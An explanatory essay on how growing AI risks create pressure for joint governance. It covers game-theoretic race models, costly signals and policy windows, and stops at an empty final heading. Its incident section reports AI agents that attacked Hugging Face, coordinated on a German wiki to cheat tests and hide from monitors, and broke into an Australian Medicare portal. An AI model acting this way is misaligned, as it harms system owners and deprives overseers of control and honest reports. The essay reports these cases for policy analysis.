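# Why growing AI risks push states and companies toward joint governance, and what resists it

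## What joint governance means and what counts as pressure toward it

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance means setting and enforcing norms for AI systems and the people who build them. Much of it happens within a single company or country, as when a firm writes a policy on when to release a model or a parliament passes a law. Joint governance means rules, standards, inspections or limits on AI, whether voluntary or binding, that several companies or states adopt together. Both a treaty and a testing standard that competing firms agreed to follow without government involvement would count.

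In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of technical research that might help prevent human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) predicted that AI's growing impacts would bring "increased pressure for states and companies to collaborate" in governing it. They reason partly that many parties will eventually have a stake in many powerful systems, because outsiders want a share in controlling a system, its creators disagree about how to use it, and competitors copy its capabilities.

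That forecast is about pressure and leaves open whether states and companies would yield to it. Critch and Krueger doubt that collaboration automatically makes anyone safer. One argument they see for it is that a committee drawn from several institutions pools their knowledge, so it is less likely to take a grave risk by accident. It also gives more weight to interests that all its members share, especially survival, than to one member's private project. But institutions that depend on each other can fail together, cooperating companies can collude against their customers, and a group can reach a false consensus.

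### AI at the end of 2026

A small number of companies, known as frontier AI companies, build the most capable models of their time. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared the newest models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first among models including Google's Gemini 4 Neon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and several Chinese models. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several checking programs. Results on everyday work are more mixed. Hong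 (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, likewise found Fable 5.2 little better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for long, difficult or very complex tasks.

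Companies train and run these models on large numbers of advanced chips in data centers. Because chips are physical goods that can be counted, they give governments a way to oversee an activity that is otherwise hard to see. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, could raise capabilities faster than people can understand or control them. That would leave little time to negotiate rules afterward.

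### Forms of joint governance, from light to heavy

The forms differ mainly in what a party gives up by taking part.

1. Sharing information costs a party some secrecy. Two governments might agree to warn each other of serious AI accidents, or two companies might exchange reports of how criminals misuse their models.
2. Common standards take away the freedom to do the job one's own way. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the community behind many of the internet's protocols, works like this and has no formal hierarchy at all.
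3. With outside inspection, a party also loses control over what others see. A company that lets independent assessors test its models can no longer decide alone which failures come to light.
4. Binding limits restrict the activity itself. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a limit of this kind. An AI counterpart might cap the computing power that goes into a single model.

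Critch and Krueger cite the internet protocols and the ozone treaty, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, as grounds for optimism about coordination. Their example on the pessimistic side is the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged far behind the machine gun and mustard gas.

The order in the list is rough, because the name of an arrangement doesn't reliably show how much it demands. A binding cap set far above anything its signatories plan to build doesn't constrain them, while a duty to report every security flaw could be a serious burden. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a better measure, defining the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

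Some scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people had thought. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign. A school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play with few mistakes if it switches from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Similarly, a good record of compliance may mean only that the treaties required little.

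In their worked example, two states each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, and each responds to cheating by suspending the deal for a while. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if a cheater faces two periods of suspension. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern carries over to AI. If every signatory finds a pact easy to keep, that is weak evidence that they could keep a demanding one.

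### Existential safety, societal impacts and who bears the cost

Existential safety means preventing AI from causing human extinction or harm of comparable moral weight. Critch and Krueger's survey covers only extinction, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Critch added harm of comparable moral weight in a separate overview of AI research areas. This brings in harder cases, such as a totalitarian regime that lasts forever, and people disagree about whether those are as bad as extinction.

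Critch and Krueger explain how AI could cause human extinction by starting with the narrow conditions people need to survive. We need oxygen, liquid water, tolerable temperatures and food, whereas machines can run under the ocean or on Mars. If someone deployed a technology that nobody could stop and that changed the Earth at least as much as humanity has, most of the ways it might change the planet would kill us. Without great care, the result would probably be fatal.

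The argument depends on treating such a technology as a random draw from all the possible ones. Developers do not build at random, and the survey acknowledges that coordinated safety work would improve the odds, though it does not estimate how much care would be enough. Its authors did not set out to show that such a catastrophe is likely, and in 2020 they judged the AI systems then in use too limited to pose an existential risk.

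Societal impacts are the broad effects of AI short of existential catastrophe, such as lost jobs, cyberattacks, manipulation and strain on electricity supply. They can still be catastrophic, which Grey and Segerie define as affecting roughly a tenth of the world's population or more. They class a risk as existential if humanity could not recover from it. A society can repair the damage from a wave of unemployment or a crippled banking system and write better rules, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

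AI's societal impacts leave victims and records. Grey and Segerie point to a public database of more than a thousand incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Concern about extinction has to rest on forecasts and on smaller failures that resemble the feared one. Public anger over lost jobs may therefore lead to rules that do nothing for existential safety, although some measures, such as outside testing, could address both kinds of risk.

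In both cases, most of the harm can fall on people other than those who create the danger. Economists call such harm an externality. Critch explained the idea through pollution in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). A driver gets to work on time, and the harm from the exhaust spreads so thinly over everyone that the driver hardly feels it. Everyone reasons the same way, so the air gets worse for all of them.

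As an example of a societal impact, suppose a company sells a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and criminals use it to break into the systems of a hospital on another continent. The hospital has to pay to rebuild its records, even though it never bought anything from the company that collects the fees.

In Critch and Krueger's existential example, one group runs a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm for its own reasons. The first group's system learns about the algorithm and gains the missing ability, and then no one can stop it. The danger came from the two groups' work combined, and neither had checked whether people could survive the combination.

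Critch thinks extinction is most likely to come about in this way, through systems with different owners. He reasons in the Future of Life Institute interview that when a failure is plainly one company's fault, the public gets angry at that company, which then has a motive to fix it. Nobody is responsible for fixing a failure that arises between three companies or two countries. This is a judgment about incentives, and no data could yet confirm it. One careless company could also cause extinction by itself, and it would have a motive to take the risk because it would keep all the profit while the losses fell on eight billion people. But unlike externalities such as ordinary pollution, extinction would also kill whoever caused it, which gives rivals a common interest in preventing it.

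### Pressure, and how to recognize it

Critch uses the term "governance demand" to mean social and political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some society-wide effect. Examples include the demands that AI be fair and that it not lead to human extinction. Consumer demand is different because customers ask for a better product. A governance demand becomes harder to dismiss once researchers have shown that companies could meet it.

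A demand of this kind counts as pressure toward joint governance only if it makes acting together more attractive relative to acting alone. Let *J* be what a company or state expects to gain by joining an arrangement, and *A* what it expects to gain by acting alone. It has reason to join when *J* is greater than *A*, and pressure is anything that raises *J* − *A*. If insurers refuse to cover companies that skip outside tests, *A* falls. If a large country admits only AI products that meet a common standard, *J* rises for everyone who wants to sell there.

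Under this definition, pressure can exist without producing an agreement. Suppose the difference is −10 in some unit, and a bad accident moves it to −2. The accident created strong pressure, but nobody has reason to sign because the difference is still negative. Other changes push the opposite way, such as a breakthrough that makes being ahead more profitable.

Outsiders cannot observe *J* and *A* directly. They have to infer them from what companies and governments say and do, and talk is a poor guide, because a company that wants common rules and a company that only wants to look responsible can publish the same statement. A step that costs the actor something is better evidence, since the second company has less reason to take it. Scholars of international relations call such steps costly signals. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sorts them into four kinds and applies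 them to AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due over time, as with continuing checks on AI systems or an accounting of the chips in data centers.
- Reducible costs also come up front, but the actor can earn them back later. Money spent on models whose workings people can interpret is an example.

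A promise carries some weight if breaking it would damage a reputation that the speaker values. It carries less weight the more the speaker could gain by breaking it, and with AI that gain might be very large. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a hard case, in which the United States tries to convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

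Two things undermine the promise. First, AI may change the balance of power, so that a penalty that looks heavy today would look trivial to a government with overwhelming superiority. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and break it. Second, intentions change, because leaders leave office and power can alter those who hold it. Patell and Guest think the promise could still work, because real adversaries are unsure whether such superiority is possible or whether the United States would abuse it, and a modest signal may be enough to keep them from a preventive war.

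Costly steps can also be misleading evidence of pressure. A company may support an expensive licensing rule because it expects to gain when smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. A company or government may also take a step it would have taken anyway, so the question Downs and colleagues ask of treaties applies here too: what would it have done if nobody had been pressing it? By that standard, a public call for a slowdown, like those of September 2026, is weak evidence of pressure. The evidence would be much stronger if a company had no commercial reason to wait but held back a finished model while its competitors kept selling theirs.

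## When shared danger makes cooperation rational for rivals

Whether a company or state gains by joining an arrangement depends largely on what its rivals do. For example, pausing alone could ruin it, even if the same pause would be safe if everyone kept it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help work out when a shared danger is enough to make rivals hold back together.

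### A race between two rivals

Suppose two rivals each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race toward more powerful AI or restrain themselves. A side that races alone gains a relative advantage *a*, and the other side loses *a*. If both race, neither gains an advantage. The probability of catastrophe rises by *q* if one side races and by *q* + *r* if both race, and each side loses *C* if a catastrophe happens.

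If both sides show restraint, each gets 0. A side that races alone gets *a* − *qC*, while its rival gets −*a* − *qC*. If both race, each gets −(*q* + *r*)*C*.

Against a rival that restrains, racing is better than restraint only if *a* > *qC*. Against a rival that races, restraint yields −*a* − *qC* and racing yields −(*q* + *r*)*C*. The term *qC* appears in both payoffs because the rival has already created that danger, so it cancels, and racing is better only if *a* > *rC*.

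Let *a* be 10 and *C* be 100, which makes a catastrophe ten times as bad as a lead is good. The table gives one side's payoffs at three levels of danger. The other side's are the same with the roles swapped.

| One side's payoff | *q* = 5%, *r* = 3% | *q* = 15%, *r* = 3% | *q* = 15%, *r* = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| It restrains, the rival races | −15 | −25 | −25 |
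| Both race | −8 | −18 | −27 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint always best |

With *q* at 5 percent and *r* at 3 percent, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 5 instead of 0. If the rival races, racing yields −8 instead of −15. So both race and end up at −8, though both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent.

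When *q* rises to 15 percent, a lone racer loses 5, so neither side wants to race if the other holds back. But a side that holds back alone gets −25, which is worse than the −18 it would get by racing too. Each side therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, which some authors call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side can gain by changing course alone.

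If *r* is also 12 percent, a side loses 27 by joining a race its rival has already started and 25 by staying out. Each side holds back even if it expects the other to race, so they don't need an agreement.

The payoffs in the assurance game also determine how much trust restraint requires. Let *p* be one side's confidence that the other will show restraint. The expected payoff is −25(1 − *p*) for restraint and −5*p* − 18(1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above 7/12, or about 58 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence is enough, because racing has the higher payoff even when the rival is certain to hold back.

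### How great the danger has to be

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that states would prefer to stop if they could trust each other to do the same. They therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of this race, although people who think an AI race is unavoidable usually have that model in mind.

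*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for cooperation to be rational. The answer depends on how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, its probability must exceed 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and at 99 times, to 1 percent. The arithmetic is sound, but the ratio is a value judgment, and a government that cares intensely about beating its rival may set it much lower than the essay does.

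The relative advantage *a* depends on how much arriving first is worth and how much accelerating improves the odds of it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline path and an accelerated one toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Suppose arriving first is worth 40 more than arriving second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Its gain from accelerating is then a quarter of 40, or 10. If the shared harm from a rushed AGI is below 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 10, they are in an assurance game. In this model a second racer adds no danger, so *r* is zero and restraint is never the better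 choice against a rival that races.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may differ in strength. Each either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, then a mutual pause is stable in the model once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, a catastrophe has to be about nine times as bad. Between those two thresholds the states are in an assurance game, in which each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

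This changes when one state has a lead. If it is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both states behave alike, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the danger is great enough to make the leader pause, but the laggard still races. The leader expects to win anyway and gains little by rushing, while the laggard has no other real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion".

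Tan (2025) is much more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models a race already under way, where the first to deploy AGI takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would harm winner and loser alike. Each side expects to suffer the catastrophe whether or not it deploys first, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision, just as *qC* did above. Rivals will then deploy even when they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the conditions under which they do this the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe becomes more damaging. Smaller disasters would not slow such a race either, because the prize would remain.

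Tan and Abraham and colleagues disagree about *q* because they make different assumptions about rivals. Tan's racers each assume that the other will keep accelerating, which makes *q* irrelevant, while Abraham and colleagues consider rivals who have yet to choose, for whom *q* matters a great deal. Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make the two sides share the prize. In the prisoner's dilemma above, sharing that cut *a* from 10 to 4 would produce an assurance game, and cutting it to 2 would make restraint the best choice in all circumstances. The second is a penalty for unsafe deployment as large as the combined harm to both players. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, but Tan still expects it to deter developers, because they cannot tell beforehand whether people would survive a failure.

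Much also depends on *r*, which gets less attention than the overall probability of doom. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, a second racer adds little danger and has little reason to stay out. If several groups' systems can cause one together, as in Critch and Krueger's example, the second racer may add as much danger as the first. Rivals would then need much less trust for restraint to be rational.

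### When the rivals disagree about the danger

Now suppose the rivals' beliefs differ. One thinks *q* is 2 percent and *r* is 1 percent, while the other thinks they are 15 and 3 percent. If its rival restrains, the unworried side expects 8 from racing and 0 from restraint. If its rival races, it expects −3 from racing and −12 from restraint, so it races in either case. The worried side would restrain if its rival did, but it can see that the rival will race. It then expects −18 from racing and −25 from restraint, so it races too.

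More alarm on one side does not help much. The worried side would still race if its estimate of *q* rose to 50 percent, because only *r* affects its choice when its rival is racing anyway. If its estimate of *r* rose to 12 percent, it would stop while its rival kept racing. And if it wrongly assumed that its rival shared its fears, it would hold back and end up at −25, the outcome it most wanted to avoid. Rising risk leads to joint restraint only if both sides perceive it and each knows that the other does.

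This condition is hard to meet because experts and governments differ widely about AI risk. Abraham and colleagues, whose model gives both countries the same beliefs, expect incentives to keep favoring acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and reports a similar argument, that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and why collective restraint would benefit them.

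### Racing by cutting corners

Real developers also choose how careful to be. Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

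Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1 (full safety). Here *e* is the enmity between teams, *n* is the number of teams, and μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage.

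The surprising result concerns information. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who learns that a competitor is close behind. (The ranking of the last two figures can reverse when enmity is low and skill counts for little.)

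The result suggests that rules forcing rivals to reveal how capable their systems are, without any commitment to restraint, could make a race worse. It does not show that rivals should withhold information from one another, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements and so can use information only to race better. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement would need.

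Safety research can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a risky technology grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the more capable version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Both consider such a disaster worse than losing.

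If researchers make the most capable version somewhat safer, states that would have waited or used the weaker version may now deploy it, and the total risk can go up. In the payoff table above, suppose *q* is 15 percent, *r* is 3 percent, and the rivals trust each other enough to restrain, so the chance of catastrophe is zero. If a safety breakthrough then cuts *q* to 5 percent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 8 percent. If further research brings *q* and *r* down to 1 percent each, they still race, but the chance falls to 2 percent.

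Partial progress on safety is therefore most dangerous when fear keeps rivals from deploying. If they would deploy anyway, any improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues do not treat this as a case against safety research, but they think researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until those results greatly reduce the risk. Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the danger in their model. They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if the rivals are bitter enough and the laggard's technology is good enough to gamble on. This is because a laggard that catches up can compete without taking that gamble.

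### What makes restraint easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines what would help competing AI companies cooperate. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safe and beneficial development, and companies can still compete in every other respect. The paper identifies five conditions that increase the incentive to cooperate. The table applies them to the assurance game above, in which a side needs to be 58 percent confident that its rival will show restraint, with one payoff improved at a time, by 3 points.

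| Condition | What it means | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side is more confident that the other will cooperate | A rival has kept earlier promises | 58% (easier to reach) |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Joint research worth 3 to each side | 47% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | A guarantee that cuts the loser's loss by 3 | 44% |
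| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains less | A fine of 3 for racing alone | 47% |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | 3 points more harm if both race | 44% |

The conditions reinforce one another. A company that has more to gain from cooperation is more likely to cooperate, which gives its competitors more reason to trust it. Distrust spreads in the same way, which is why openness about intentions helps. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products less profitable, so in the table's terms, these companies have little advantage to gain by defecting.

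Rivals often need an organization to create these conditions. The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the classic account of how one can help in *After Hegemony* (1984). States with common interests may still fail to cooperate because they know too little about each other and because negotiating every issue from scratch takes too much time and effort. International institutions can reduce both problems, even without the power to compel anyone. They define what counts as cheating, collect information about who is complying and bring the same governments together year after year, so that a government that cheats is trusted less in its other dealings too.

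In an assurance game, such help may be enough. If an institution raises each side's confidence that the other will hold back from 50 to 60 percent, restraint becomes the better choice even though the payoffs are the same. This requires some way to check compliance. In a prisoner's dilemma, better information is not enough, so the institution must also add penalties or rewards. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when states believe their survival is at stake.

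When the stakes are lower, outside penalties do seem to matter. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, as an example of industry self-regulation. Experts generally rate it above a similar program in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator can back it with sanctions. Rivals can also offer rewards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

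How hard it is to provide safety also depends on whose efforts count. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett drew this distinction among goods that benefit every country. Deflecting an asteroid takes one capable country, while slowing climate change depends on all countries' combined efforts. Eradicating smallpox was what economists call a weakest-link problem. Success depended on the country that did least, because a virus that survived anywhere could return everywhere.

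AI safety is a weakest-link problem to the extent that a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. Other developers cannot make up for that carelessness by being more careful, and each has less reason to take precautions if it expects someone else to skip them. This is an assurance game with many players, and cooperation becomes harder as their number grows. Suppose each developer is 95 percent likely to be careful, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are careful is 90 percent with two developers, 77 percent with five and 60 percent with ten, which is barely above the 58 percent required for cooperation in the two-player game. Some developers may also be willing to be careful but lack the means. In the smallpox campaign, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for vaccination, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

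### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, and adding more usually makes restraint harder. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states in the race would make a pause rational in a narrower range of conditions. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

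Simple models that assume a single, final choice are also unrealistic, and probably too gloomy. Companies and governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against cheating. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends the game. Suppose each country restrains itself until the other accelerates, then accelerates forever. Suppose also that accelerating alone brings a gain of 10, the shared loss is 5, and profits before AGI arrives are equal whatever the countries do. This is a prisoner's dilemma if played once, but in the repeated game restraint holds as long as AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any one round, because a country gains from cheating only if AGI arrives before the other side responds.

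The model keeps that chance constant from round to round. In reality it would presumably rise as the technology advanced, so an understanding that had lasted for years could break down near the end, when it mattered most. But other dangers may grow too. Root (2026) adds accumulating existential and systemic risks in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

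It is also not always clear what counts as racing. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can invest in safety to any degree, may neglect it unintentionally, and may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. Permanent retaliation is therefore a dangerous strategy, since one misunderstanding could end cooperation for good. The prize for being first is also uncertain. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneer by learning from its mistakes, and if that is true of AI, the prize, *a*, could be small.

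Finally, all these models treat a country as one person. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration faces an election every four years, which may lead it to choose policies that do not serve the country's long-term interests. A leader may also have private reasons to race. One reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that, for an individual in power, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Voters can discourage racing. A government that expects them to punish it for an AI disaster will consider the loss of political support as well as the damage, and it may start doing so after accidents far too small to threaten the country.

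## How incidents and social harms become demands for rules

Voters can punish a government for an AI accident only if they hear about it and believe the government could have prevented it. A harm usually leads to a rule only after news of it spreads, people blame something that a rule could change, and officials who could make the rule decide that it deserves their time. Joint governance also requires other companies or governments to adopt the rule.

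### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon drew on nearly 250 interviews with people in and around the US federal government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely apart from each other. Specialists work on proposals for years without any particular crisis in mind, while elections and the public mood follow their own course. A new law becomes likely during a policy window, a short period when a pressing problem or a change of government lets advocates attach a proposal they already have to something officials care about. The window closes when officials think they have dealt with the problem, give up on it, or turn to the next one.

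In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland calls the disasters that open such windows "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the damage falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of them at about the same time, so nobody can prepare a reassuring account in advance. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the political consequences depended heavily on whether an organized group was ready to use the event.

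Oil spills show how an incident can lead to a joint rule. Congress had argued about liability for spills for well over a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act phased in a requirement that tankers in American waters have double hulls. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a similar requirement for tankers worldwide. The American requirement spread partly because few shipping companies could afford to stay out of American ports.

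Most events do not lead to new rules. They usually stall after getting attention, because a politician can express alarm in an afternoon, but passing a law takes months, requires allies and often means fighting an industry.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Another group of agents had used a nearly dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and hide from human monitors. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the company confirmed the wiki activity only after Reuters reported it in September.

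By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the four newest all dated from June and that the company did not know about three of them until August or September. These cases were poor focusing events by Birkland's definition, because the public learned of them months late and mostly from the company itself.

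The incidents still produced demands for rules. In July a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited the rogue agents in asking for a vote on their 2025 bill to set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. This is the pattern Kingdon described, in which people attach an old proposal to a new problem. But Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled no action on AI before a six-week recess. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

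At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley proposed making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Several of his Republican colleagues replied that the United States must not fall behind China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) also reports that AI executives had signed a commitment to safety controls and audits at the White House the day before, which Trump called "morally binding". The commitment was joint, since competing companies accepted the same text, but voluntary.

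Europe already had a binding joint rule. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when. No American law required such a report, so members of Congress could only ask for information. Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether there were cases similar to the Hugging Face attack.

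### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct the delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but did not tell the Australian agency until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days.

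Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The review had asked the government only to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty to report incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese went further in November. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator, financial penalties and legal standards, including rapid notification of incidents, for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The government intends to legislate in 2027.

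Albanese also stressed the need for global safeguards, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. The response so far is national, but a condition for entering a market can affect foreign companies, much as the American tanker rule did. Australia is a far smaller market than the United States, though, so a company might prefer to withhold a product there. The demand probably advanced further than in Washington because the government was the victim and the company was foreign. Australia also has no leading AI company of its own, so it gives up little relative advantage by adopting strict rules.

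### A near miss and a resignation

On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that word of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Attacks soon succeeded against decoy servers, but five days after the release SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. The organizations involved responded across borders with patches and precautions rather than new rules. A successful repair leaves few victims to demand a law, and in this case AI had also helped the defenders.

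No accident prompted Jacob Coxon's resignation. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on September 8 that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 115 million views. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

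Better-known researchers had said similar things to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centers had prepared the audience. He also points to Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

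Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause advanced AI. Some of the reaction was explicitly about joint governance. A former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. In Congress, the demand stalled almost at once. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that the House had four working days left before the election and that its leaders showed little urgency. Because there was no damage to inspect, skeptics could treat the warning as one more opinion. Even some Democrats were unmoved, and one senior member said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

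### Jobs, data centers and the midterm elections

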